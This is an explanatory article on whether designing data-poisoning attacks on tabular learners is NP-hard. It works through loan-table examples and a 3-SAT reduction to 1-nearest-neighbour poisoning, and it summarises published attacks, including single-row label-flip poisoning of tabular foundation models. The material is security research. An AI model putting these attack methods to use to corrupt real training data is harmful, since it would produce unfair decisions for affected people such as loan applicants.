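# Computational hardness of designing data-poisoning attacks on tabular learning: reductions from 3-SAT and what they imply

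## Poisoned training tables and NP-hardness: the background

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model. In tabular learning, those data form a training table. Each row is an example, such as a past loan, and the columns hold the example's features (income, debts, age) and the label the model should learn to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. An attacker who can write to the table before training can make the model less accurate overall, or wrong about one particular person. Large changes tend to attract notice, so the attacker has to choose which few values to change and what to change them to. For several learning methods this choice is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can make it both quickly and correctly for every table unless the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP is false. One way to prove such a result is to rewrite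 a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a poisoning problem.

### A loan table with one false income

Suppose a bank has records of six old loans.

| Row | Income (thousands) | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | no |
| 2 | 30 | no |
| 3 | 40 | no |
| 4 | 50 | yes |
| 5 | 60 | yes |
| 6 | 70 | yes |

The bank's learning method calculates the average income of the borrowers who repaid (60) and of those who did not (30), then gives each new applicant the label of the nearer average. The boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at 45, so an applicant who earns 48 gets the prediction "yes" and receives the loan.

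Now someone changes a single cell, the value at one row and column, before the bank trains its model, raising the income in row 6 from 70 to 94. The average for repaid loans rises to 68, the boundary moves to 49, and the bank rejects the same applicant. The model still correctly labels all six original loans, so a quick check against the old records would miss the change.

An attacker who cannot enter a false income might still be able to delete one, say the 20 in row 1. The effect depends on the pipeline, meaning every step between the table and the predictions: filling in missing values, encoding categories as numbers, training, and any processing of the model's output. If the pipeline fills the gap with 50, the average of the other five incomes, the boundary moves to 50 and the applicant at 48 loses the loan. If it drops incomplete rows instead, the boundary moves only to 47.5 and the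 applicant keeps the loan. Any claim about how hard an attack is to find therefore has to specify the pipeline.

These attacks all happen before training. In evasion, the attacker changes an input after training, leaving the table and the model as they were. For example, an applicant who earns 43 writes 46 on the form, and the unpoisoned model, with its boundary at 45, approves the loan. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction, placing poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

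Poisoning and evasion are easy to confuse in experimental results because both lower a model's score. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a model trained on clean peer-to-peer loan records had an AUC of 0.906 on clean test loans (AUC measures how well a model ranks good loans above bad ones; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Its AUC fell to 0.870 on test loans altered with the fast gradient sign method, which nudges each input in the direction that raises the model's error. The share of defaults it caught fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. The training records were clean in both cases, so these evasion results give no evidence about what poisoning would have done.

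Poisoning attacks also differ in how widely the damage spreads. The false income in row 6 affects only applicants who earn between 45 and 49. Suppose the attacker instead changes two labels, row 1 to "yes" and row 6 to "no". The average income is now 43.3 for "yes" and 46.7 for "no". The boundary is still at 45, but the model now predicts default for everyone above it and repayment for everyone below, and it gets all six original loans wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that degrade a model's overall performance availability poisoning, and these usually show up in routine accuracy figures. They use the term targeted poisoning for attacks that change predictions on a few chosen samples, which they describe as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

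*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests about the simplest targeted attack possible on models that read a table of labelled rows when they make a prediction, without training on it, so that this table takes the place of the training table. The attack overwrites one random row with an exact copy of the row whose prediction the attacker wants to spoil, but with the wrong label. Across 30 public datasets, with tables of 432 to 2,400 rows, that one row flipped on average 53% of the predictions that the model TabICL had got right, and 65% for the model TabPFN. Three such rows flipped almost all of them. The same copy with its true label flipped almost none. The attack hardly changed performance on the other test rows. Predictions of a random forest trained on the same poisoned rows also flipped almost always, but those of a logistic regression hardly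 did.

Alparslan's attacker didn't need to search for an attack, since copying the row was enough. The computational question arises when the attacker is more restricted (for example, allowed to alter a few incomes but no labels) or must affect many test rows at once, because finding a good attack may then require a search.

### Many candidates do not make a problem hard

The large number of possible attacks does not prove that this search is hard. A table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns has 10,000 cells, and there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to pick ten of them, even before the attacker chooses new values. Testing each candidate also requires training a new model, which makes this a bilevel problem (one optimisation inside another).

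The shortest route between two places can be found without listing every route. Suppose a road map has fifty stages, each with two ways to reach the next junction. There are 2⁵⁰ complete routes, or about 10¹⁵, but it is enough to keep the shorter way at each stage, because swapping it into any route that uses the longer one would shorten that route. This takes only fifty comparisons. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method, extends this idea to any network whose roads have non-negative lengths. It takes on the order of m + n log n steps for n junctions and m roads. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026) reduced this to m√(log n · log log n) for networks with few roads per junction in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*.

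Both methods run in polynomial time, the usual formal criterion for a fast algorithm. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on any input of length n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Finding the longest route that visits no junction twice is NP-hard on general networks, even though the candidate routes are the same as in the previous problem. The two problems differ in whether there is a way to avoid enumerating the candidates. In *Gardens of Forking Paths*, Moore describes a hard problem as one where the only recourse is to search methodically through a vast landscape of possible solutions.

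Some poisoning problems can be solved without checking every combination of edits. Suppose the attacker of the loan table may raise up to k incomes to a ceiling of 100, and wants to push the midpoint between the two averages as high as possible. Each raise adds a fixed amount to the midpoint, regardless of the attacker's other edits, so the attacker can compute that amount for every income and choose the k largest. Hardness tends to come from edits that interact, so that the value of one depends on which others the attacker makes. Proving that such a problem has no shortcut takes a different kind of argument from counting combinations.

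### 3-SAT, reductions and NP-hardness

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. The decision version of "What is the shortest route?" is "Is there a route of at most 100 kilometres?" The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.

3-SAT is a decision problem about logical formulas. A variable is either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins three literals with "or", so it is true when at least one of them is. A formula joins clauses with "and". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, uses this example with five variables and three clauses:

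(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₄ or x₅) and (x₂ or x₃ or not x₅)

The table gives the values of the literals under two assignments, written in the order x₁ to x₅.

| Clause | Assignment 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Assignment 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | 1, 1, 1: true | 0, 0, 0: false |
| not x₁ or x₄ or x₅ | 0, 0, 1: true | 1, 0, 1: true |
| x₂ or x₃ or not x₅ | 0, 1, 0: true | 1, 0, 0: true |

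The first assignment satisfies the formula. The second fails because one false clause makes the whole formula false. The answer for this formula is "yes", and the instance is easy because 20 of the 32 possible assignments work. With 100 variables there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. Gao cites a randomised search by Uwe Schöning whose running time grows roughly as (4/3)ˢ for s variables, which is about 3 × 10¹² at s = 100. This is far faster than trying every assignment but still exponential, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

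Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses, so 3-SAT is in NP. A decision problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, and no certificate passes the check on a "no" instance. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. The definition does not require any short evidence that a formula has no satisfying assignment. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP.

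A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If such a translation exists, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A: translate, then run it. Gao's paper begins with one that turns logic into arithmetic. Give the literal x₁ the value x₁ and the literal "not x₁" the value 1 − x₁. A clause whose literals have values a, b and c is then true exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0. To keep the equations quadratic, the translation adds a helper unknown u for each clause and splits the condition in two:

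u = (1 − a)(1 − b) and u(1 − c) = 0

Each unknown also has an equation of the form x² = x, which forces it to be 0 or 1. For the first clause above, the conditions are u = (1 − x₁)x₂ and u(1 − x₃) = 0. The failing assignment gives u = 1, so the second equation becomes 1 = 0. The example becomes 14 equations in 8 unknowns. A formula with s variables and m clauses becomes s + 3m equations in s + m unknowns, so the translation stays small and quick to write down.

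For the translation to be correct, every satisfying assignment must give a solution of the equations (completeness), and every solution must give a satisfying assignment (soundness). Without soundness, an unsatisfiable formula might produce equations that have a solution.

An NP-hard problem is one that all NP problems reduce to. An NP-hard problem that itself belongs to NP is NP-complete. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found a general way to translate any problem in NP into a logical formula. It follows that 3-SAT is NP-complete. Since one reduction can follow another, reducing 3-SAT to a new problem is enough to prove the new problem NP-hard.

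Quadratic equations also show how NP-hard differs from NP-complete. If the unknowns can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a system has a solution is NP-complete, because the problem is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked quickly. If the unknowns can be whole numbers of any size, the problem is still NP-hard, but it is not in NP, because a theorem from 1970 shows that no algorithm can solve it.

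To prove a poisoning problem hard, one translates 3-SAT into poisoning. The reverse translation shows only that a 3-SAT solver could also find attacks, which is useful but doesn't establish hardness. Janičić (2025), in *A SAT-based Approach for Specification, Analysis, and Justification of Reductions...*, lists reducing in the wrong direction among the common errors in NP-completeness proofs, along with proving only one direction of the equivalence and forgetting to show that the problem is in NP.

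### What hardness assumes

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. The question was still open in late November 2026. On 25 November, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public project in which more than a hundred AI agents had worked on it without finding an answer. A related question was settled that week, when Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported both proofs and noted that P versus NP remained unsolved. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, so it is a reasonable assumption to make when interpreting a hardness proof.

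Even if P differs from NP, NP-hardness only rules out polynomial-time algorithms that are correct on every input. Particular instances, and whole families of them, can still be easy. Whether typical instances are hard is a separate question, called average-case hardness. Janičić notes that satisfiability solvers now settle some industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or P might differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

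## Stating the attack as a yes-or-no problem

A hardness proof applies to a decision problem, so "find the worst attack on this training table" must first be restated as a yes-or-no question. The same edit can succeed under one pipeline and fail under another, as the deleted income in the loan table showed. The question must therefore specify how the pipeline turns the edited table into a model, as well as what the attacker may edit, which new values are possible, how much editing the budget allows, and how much damage counts as success.

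### The choices in three published versions

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) studies an attacker who adds rows to the table. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who flips labels so that a linear classifier gives a single test row the label the attacker wants. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also adds rows, but the model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan.

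| Choice | Costa and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit set | new rows with preset labels | label flips | new rows, features and label |
| Allowed values | features from 0 to 1 | two labels | real numbers within bounds |
| Budget | a fixed number of rows | fewer than κ flips | a fixed number of rows |
| Learner | logistic regression with a ridge penalty | any linear classifier that fits the edited labels | mainly linear regression |
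| Ties between models | impossible | go the attacker's way | left open in the formula |
| Preprocessing | features already scaled to 0–1 | none | scaling by the clean table's mean and spread |
| Damage measure | logistic loss on the clean training rows | the label of one test row | squared error on validation rows |
| Threshold | none, the attacker maximises | the test row gets the chosen label | none, the attacker maximises |

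An attacker might instead change individual cells or blank them out, and the budget might count cells, count rows, or limit the total size of the changes. The limits on values matter because if the attacker of the loan table could enter any income, one very large value in a "repaid" row would push the boundary as high as they liked, and the decision problem would be trivial.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but it can change the attack problem. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scale each column using the mean and standard deviation of the clean data, and leave attacks on the scaling itself to future work. If a pipeline instead computes these from the edited table, changing one cell alters every scaled value in its column. A proof for one version of the problem does not necessarily apply to the other.

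### The bilevel form and its threshold

Write D for the clean table, Φₖ(D) for the set of tables the attacker can produce from it within budget k, and w for the model's parameters. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L_test(w\*) over tables D′ in Φₖ(D),
where w\* minimises L_train(w, D′) over w.

The outer problem is to choose the edits, and the inner problem is to train the model on the edited table. The attacker can influence w\* only through the table. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that for a targeted attack the outer maximisation becomes a minimisation, because the attacker wants a low loss on their chosen wrong answer.

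The attack becomes a decision problem when we add a damage target τ and ask whether some table D′ in Φₖ(D) produces a trained model with L_test(w\*) ≥ τ. Repeating the question with different values of τ narrows down the worst possible damage. Fixing τ and varying k instead finds the smallest k for which an attack succeeds. Gupta and colleagues use this second approach, defining robustness as the smallest number of label flips that achieves the target and asking whether it is below κ.

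The formula is still ambiguous if several models minimise the training loss equally well. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives a small example. A leader picks x to minimise the objective |x| + y, and a follower responds with the y between 0 and 1 that minimises −xy. The follower's best response is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but at x = 0 every y is equally good, so the leader's objective could be anything from 0 to 1. The optimistic convention breaks ties in the leader's favour, so x = 0 is the best choice and gives an objective of 0. The pessimistic convention breaks ties against the leader, so x = 0 gives an objective of 1. Negative values of x close to 0 then bring the objective arbitrarily close to 0, but no x makes it exactly 0.

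In poisoning, the attacker is the leader and training is the follower. The optimistic question is whether *some* optimal model does the damage, and the pessimistic one is whether *every* optimal model does. The two questions are the same for Costa and colleagues because their ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared size of the coefficients, curves the training loss upwards in every direction and leaves exactly one minimum. Solla and Royset (2026) point out in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* that without such curvature, the leader's objective may have several values at one point or jump between neighbouring points.

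Gupta and colleagues' definition is easier for the attacker to satisfy than either convention. An attack succeeds if some linear classifier fits all the edited labels and gives the test row the chosen label, even though a real training method might return another classifier that fits the same labels and labels the test row correctly. The definition suits their setting, in which the attacker doesn't know the training method, but their hardness result doesn't by itself cover an attack on a particular method such as logistic regression.

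### Changing one choice in the loan table

In the example of the bank's six loans, the boundary is at 45. If the attacker can only replace a borrower's income with that borrower's household income, and only in the three "repaid" rows, each of those three income cells has one possible new value.

| Row | Recorded income | Household income | Rise in the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 62 | 2 |
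| 5 | 60 | 78 | 3 |
| 6 | 70 | 94 | 4 |

Each raise lifts the "repaid" average by a third of its size and the boundary by a sixth. The attacker may change all three cells and wants the bank to reject an applicant who earns 52.5. The answer is yes, because the three edits together move the boundary to 54. A larger table with a budget of k cells is no harder, since the k largest raises are still the best choice.

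Now suppose the attacker also needs a loan and earns 53.5. The table, pipeline, edit set and budget stay the same, but the damage target now requires the bank to reject the applicant who earns 52.5 and accept the attacker. The boundary must fall between 52.5 and 53.5, which requires a total rise of exactly 8. The possible totals are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so the answer is no.

With many rows, the new version contains the subset-sum problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a given total. An instance with n numbers becomes n "repaid" rows. The row for each number a has a possible raise of 2na, which moves the boundary by exactly a. The two applicants are placed half a unit on either side of the boundary that the required total would produce, and the budget is n. An attack succeeds exactly when some of the numbers add up to the total,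 so the extra condition in the damage target makes a problem that could be solved by sorting NP-hard.

This hardness also depends on how the table stores its numbers. Salas, discussing the optimisation version of subset sum under the name knapsack, warns that its hardness assumes numbers written in binary, where a few more digits can mean a much larger value. A program can list every total reachable with the first row, then with the first two, and so on. The number of steps is roughly n times the target total. This is quick if the incomes are whole thousands, so the attack is hard only for tables whose values have many digits.

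### When retraining can check an attack

To show that an attack problem is in NP, we can use the list of edits as the certificate. The checker applies the edits to the table, confirms that they respect the edit set and the budget, runs the pipeline, measures the damage and compares it with τ. This takes polynomial time if the list is short, the pipeline is deterministic and runs in polynomial time, and the damage is quick to compute. Both versions of the loan problem meet these conditions, since training only computes two averages. If the pipeline uses random numbers, the problem statement can include the seed.

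A program can't always write down a real-valued model exactly. The optimum of a logistic regression, for example, usually has infinitely many digits. Deciding whether a loss is above or below τ might also take a great many digits if the two are extremely close. The usual solution is to define the model as the output of a particular program at a stated precision. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues in effect do this in their linear regression experiments. They start from zero and make between 30 and 70 passes of gradient descent over the table, which a checker can repeat exactly.

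Gupta and colleagues propose two possible certificates, the classifier or the edited labels. The labels are safer because they take one bit per row, whereas a classifier's weights could in principle need many digits. Checking the labels means deciding whether some linear classifier fits them and also gives the test row the chosen label. Each row has to fall on the correct side of the boundary, so the conditions are linear inequalities. Linear programming can check these in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. The paper suggests Gaussian elimination for this step, but that method solves equations, not inequalities.

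Retraining the model is not a quick way to check an attack if training is itself intractable. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the example of monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "predict yes when columns 2, 5 and 7 are all yes". Finding the monotone conjunction that makes the fewest errors on a table is NP-hard, so a checker that had to retrain such a model would need to solve an NP-hard problem before it could measure any damage. In practice a pipeline would use a fast approximate method, and the check is quick again if the problem statement names that method as the learner.

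If the attack must succeed for every optimal model, the question becomes "is there an edit such that, for all optimal models, the damage is at least τ?" Retraining once produces only one of those models, so it may not be enough to check an edit. Questions of this "there is ... for all" form belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is larger. Salas reports that in bilevel problems with whole-number variables, even checking a proposed solution is NP-hard, and the decision problem is as hard as anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

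A problem stated with "for all" can still be in NP. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, proved that both the optimistic and the pessimistic versions are in NP when the objectives and constraints at both levels are linear. The certificate lists the variables that determine the follower's optimum, and the checker then solves a system of linear inequalities. The certificate omits the solution itself because writing it out might take too many digits. The pessimistic version needs several such lists, including one for the optimal response that hurts the leader most. Researchers had long known that the linear problem was NP-hard, but Buchheim knew of no earlier published proof that it was in NP.

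### Choosing edits, training, and not seeing the pipeline

An attack problem can be difficult because the edits are hard to choose, because the model is hard to train, or because the attacker can't see how the pipeline works. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) describes flipping a limited number of labels as an NP-hard "subset selection problem, that includes SVM learning as a subproblem". An SVM, or support vector machine, is a classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin. Training one takes polynomial time, so any NP-hardness must come from choosing which labels to flip. Any NP-hardness in attacking a nearest-neighbour learner must also come from choosing the edits, because training that learner only means storing the table.

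With monotone conjunctions, the problem is hard even when the budget is zero. If damage means errors on the training table, a polynomial-time method for deciding whether the best rule makes at least τ errors would imply P = NP. A hardness proof that relied on this would be a result about training, not poisoning.

Limited access restricts what the attacker knows. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a system that treats the whole pipeline as a black box and reruns it to score each candidate corruption. If a pipeline behaves normally unless someone edits one secret combination of 50 cells, an attacker who sees only its outputs may need about 2⁵⁰ runs to find the combination, even if P = NP, while one who can read the code may find it at once. NP-hardness concerns the attacker who knows everything about the table and the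 pipeline and still has to work out what to change.

### Hardness borrowed from bilevel optimisation

Poisoning is a bilevel problem, but the NP-hardness of bilevel optimisation does not by itself make poisoning NP-hard, because the general result depends on being free to design the inner problem. In the standard construction, which Buchheim describes, each outer variable xᵢ between 0 and 1 has a matching inner variable yᵢ, which the inner problem maximises subject to yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ. This makes yᵢ equal to the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so the outer constraint yᵢ = 0 forces xᵢ to be exactly 0 or 1. A linear bilevel problem can therefore express any optimisation over yes-or-no choices with linear constraints.

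An attacker cannot choose the inner problem. It is whatever the learner minimises, such as squared error or logistic loss, and the attacker influences it only through permitted edits to a table. A hardness proof therefore requires tables on which that particular learner behaves like the yᵢ. Writing poisoning as a bilevel program reduces poisoning to bilevel optimisation, but a hardness proof must reduce a known hard problem to poisoning. The shortest-route problem, for example, can be written as an integer program, and integer programming is NP-hard, but this does not make the shortest-route problem NP-hard.

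Hardness is just as easy to prove if an instance may include any pipeline. The pipeline could be a program that reads certain cells as true or false, evaluates a 3-SAT formula on them, and outputs a useless model when the formula is true. Finding an attack is then NP-hard, but this doesn't show whether attacking logistic regression or decision trees is hard. An informative result fixes an ordinary learner and lets only the table, the edits and the targets vary.

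Robustness certification offers a clear example of a problem that is hard in general but has easy instances. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute how many label flips a prediction can withstand. An earlier method for very wide neural networks used a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard in general, and could handle only a few hundred training rows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that under certain conditions the complexity can be "reduced from NP-hard to polynomial time". More precisely, the general form of the program remains NP-hard, but the instances that arise under those conditions can be solved in polynomial time. The same paper treats a group of N classifiers, trained on separate parts of the table, that vote among K classes. Trying every combination of votes takes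 on the order of K × 2^(NK) steps, but their method needs only about N² for each class.

Recent papers still base hardness claims on general bilevel optimisation in this way. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues combine damage and the risk of detection in one bilevel objective and write that "Solving Eq. (4) is strongly NP-Hard". Strongly NP-hard means hard even when all the numbers are small, so the claim would rule out the kind of shortcut that works for the loan table. They support it only by citing J. F. Bard's general textbook on bilevel optimisation. They add that the problem is usually non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but non-convexity doesn't prove NP-hardness either. As it stands, the claim is a conjecture about regression poisoning, though it may well be true. Their experiments don't depend on it, because they search with gradients and measure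 the resulting damage.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) write even more loosely that "finding the most optimal items is typically equivalent to an NP-complete problem". This claim is about detecting poisoned data, not designing an attack, and their only support for it is one earlier paper on detection. They also do not state the decision problem. NP-completeness is a property of a specific yes-or-no question, so a proof would have to specify an edit set, a learner and a threshold.

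## Building a reduction from 3-SAT, with a worked example

To prove a poisoning problem NP-hard, we turn any 3-SAT formula into a training table that can be attacked successfully exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. The usual construction gives each variable a cell that the attacker can set to 0 or 1, so the attacker's edits define an assignment. Each clause becomes a test row. Gadgets, here a few fixed training rows, make the model mislabel a test row exactly when its clause is true. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels every test row, which happens exactly when every clause is true. It is easy to mix up the direction and match true clauses with correct predictions. They match wrong predictions because the attacker is the one trying to satisfy the formula.

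*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) applies the recipe to evasion, which needs a simpler construction. The model adds up the outputs of many decision trees and predicts the positive class when the total is above zero. An input has one feature per variable, and a value above 0.5 counts as true. Each of the m clauses becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The leaf reached when all three literals are false holds −m, and every other leaf holds 1. The total is m if the input makes every clause true, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 otherwise. Finding any input that the model labels positive is therefore as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

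In a poisoning proof we choose only the table, whereas an evasion proof lets us write the model down directly. We must therefore show that the learner produces a model with the right behaviour after every edit the attacker might make to the table. For a decision-tree learner, this means working out which splits it would make after each edit. Nearest-neighbour learning is a good first example because training only stores the table, so we avoid this difficulty.

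### The table

The construction below is an illustration made for this text, not a published theorem. The learner is 1-nearest-neighbour, which gives each test row the label of the closest training row. Closeness is measured by squared Euclidean distance, the sum over all columns of the squared difference between the two rows.

The reduction starts with a formula that has n variables and m clauses, each on three distinct variables. 3-SAT is still NP-complete with this restriction because we can convert any other clauses. We can delete a clause that contains both a variable and its negation, since it is always true, and replace a shorter clause such as (a or b) with the pair (a or b or u) and (a or b or not u), where u is a new variable.

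The table has a numeric column, z, and one yes/no column per variable, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Preprocessing fills every missing yes/no value with 1/2.

| Row | How many | Yes/no columns | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test row j | one per clause | 1 for each positive literal of clause j, 0 for each negated one, blank elsewhere | 0 | plus |
| Guard row j | one per clause | the same as test row j | s | plus |
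| Editable row | one | all 0 | n | minus |

The training table consists of the guard rows and the editable row. The attacker may change any of the n zeros in the editable row to 1, and may change its z from n to 0. The budget is n + 1 cells, enough to make all of these edits at once. The damage target is m errors, one on every test row.

Guard row j differs from test row j only in z, so the squared distance between them is s². Test row j gets the correct label unless a row labelled minus is closer than the guard. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) uses similar "guards" to prove that finding the smallest set of features that fixes a prediction is NP-hard. In that proof, a row labelled minus represents an edge of a graph and has a 1 in the columns of the edge's two endpoints. Its two guards are copies with one of those 1s changed to 0. Fixing an endpoint's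 feature at 0 ensures that one of the guards is always closer than the minus row.

To choose s, suppose that the attacker has set z to 0, and compare the editable row with test row j column by column. If a literal of clause j is true under the attacker's values, the two rows match in that column and it adds nothing. If the literal is false, they differ by 1 and the column adds 1. In each of the other n − 3 columns, the test row has 1/2 and the editable row has 0 or 1, so the column adds 1/4 either way. The squared distance is therefore

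(number of false literals in clause j) + (n − 3)/4.

This is at most 2 + (n − 3)/4 when the clause is true, and exactly 3 + (n − 3)/4 when it is false. We choose s so that s² lies strictly between these two values. The blanks keep a variable from affecting the test rows of clauses that don't contain it, because 1/2 is equally far from 0 and 1.

### Both directions of the proof

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that attacking a neural network by changing its input is NP-hard, also by a reduction from 3-SAT. They define the construction, prove each implication as a separate lemma, and then combine the two lemmas with the fact that the construction takes polynomial time. The same steps work here, once we check that the model makes no errors before the attack.

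In the clean table, the editable row has z = n, so it is at least n² away from every test row. Since n ≥ 3, we have s² < 3 + (n − 3)/4 ≤ n < n², so guard row j is closer to test row j than the editable row is. Every guard has the label plus, so the nearest training row has the correct label whichever guard it is.

*If the formula is satisfiable, some attack causes m errors.* The attacker copies a satisfying assignment into the n cells and sets z to 0. The assignment leaves at most two false literals in each clause, so the editable row is at most 2 + (n − 3)/4 from every test row, which is less than s². Every guard is at least s² from every test row, because the z column alone contributes that much. The editable row is therefore the nearest neighbour of all m test rows, so they all get the label minus.

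*If an attack causes m errors, the formula is satisfiable.* Take any allowed attack that causes m errors. It must set z to 0, because with z = n the editable row is at least n² away from every test row, whatever its other cells contain, and the model makes no errors. Test row j gets the label minus only if the editable row is closer to it than guard row j is, so the number of false literals in clause j plus (n − 3)/4 is less than s². Clause j then has at most two false literals, which makes it true. This holds for every j, so the values in the n cells satisfy the formula.

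The training and test rows together have (2m + 1)(n + 1) cells. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 80,901 cells, which a program can write out almost instantly. The attack problem is also in NP. The certificate is the new contents of the editable row, and checking it only requires computing the distance from each test row to each training row. The problem is therefore NP-complete even though the attacker controls just one row.

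### Four variables and three clauses

Take n = 4 and the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₄) and (x₁ or not x₃ or not x₄).

Here (n − 3)/4 is 0.25, so s² must lie strictly between 2.25 and 3.25. With s = 1.6, s² is 2.56. This gives the following rows.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank | 0 | plus |
| Test 2 | 0 | 0 | blank | 1 | 0 | plus |
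| Test 3 | 1 | blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | plus |
| Guard 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank | 1.6 | plus |
| Guard 2 | 0 | 0 | blank | 1 | 1.6 | plus |
| Guard 3 | 1 | blank | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | plus |
| Editable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | minus |

Suppose the attacker changes x₁ to 1 and z to 0, which corresponds to the assignment 1000. Against test row 1, the editable row matches in x₁, differs by 1 in x₂ and x₃, and differs by 1/2 in x₄. The squared distance is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, which is less than 2.56, so test row 1 gets the wrong label. The next table lists the distances for this attack, two other attacks, and the clean table.

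| Editable row | To test 1 | To test 2 | To test 3 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, z = 4 (clean) | 19.25 | 17.25 | 17.25 | 0 |
| 1000, z = 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0000, z = 0 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1100, z = 0 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

The assignment 0000 makes the first clause false, which leaves the editable row 3.25 from test row 1. The guard is closer, at 2.56, so test row 1 keeps its correct label. The assignment 1100 is the successful attack with x₂ also flipped. The extra flip brings the editable row closer to test row 1 but pushes it too far from test row 2, so the attacker loses the error on test row 2. These edits interact, unlike the raised incomes in the loan table.

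The example is small enough to check all 16 assignments. Each clause rules out two of them, and no assignment violates more than one clause, so ten give a successful attack.

The construction can also be tested on an unsatisfiable formula. The smallest convenient one has three variables and all eight clauses that use each variable once, from (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) to (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃). Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. With n = 3 there are no blanks, the distance is the number of false literals, and s = 1.6 still works because s² = 2.56 lies between 2 and 3. Whatever the attacker writes in the three cells, setting z to 0 gives seven errors, never eight. The correct answer to the attack problem is therefore "no", although an attacker can always reach a seven-eighths share of errors quickly in this construction.

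### When cells can be blank or hold any value from 0 to 1

The proof depends on the editable cells holding only 0 or 1. If the attacker could also leave them blank, preprocessing would fill them with 1/2, as it does for the blanks in the test rows. Suppose the attacker blanks all n cells and sets z to 0. Each of the three columns in clause j adds 1/4, and the other columns add nothing because both rows hold 1/2. The editable row is at squared distance 0.75 from every test row, whichever literals the clauses contain. Since s² is always greater than 2, every test row gets the wrong label.

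This attack works for every formula, satisfiable or not, so we can no longer use the attack problem to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. On the eight-clause formula, it causes eight errors, although no assignment satisfies all eight clauses. The attacker also doesn't need to search for anything. The same thing happens if the columns accept any value from 0 to 1, since the attacker can enter 0.5.

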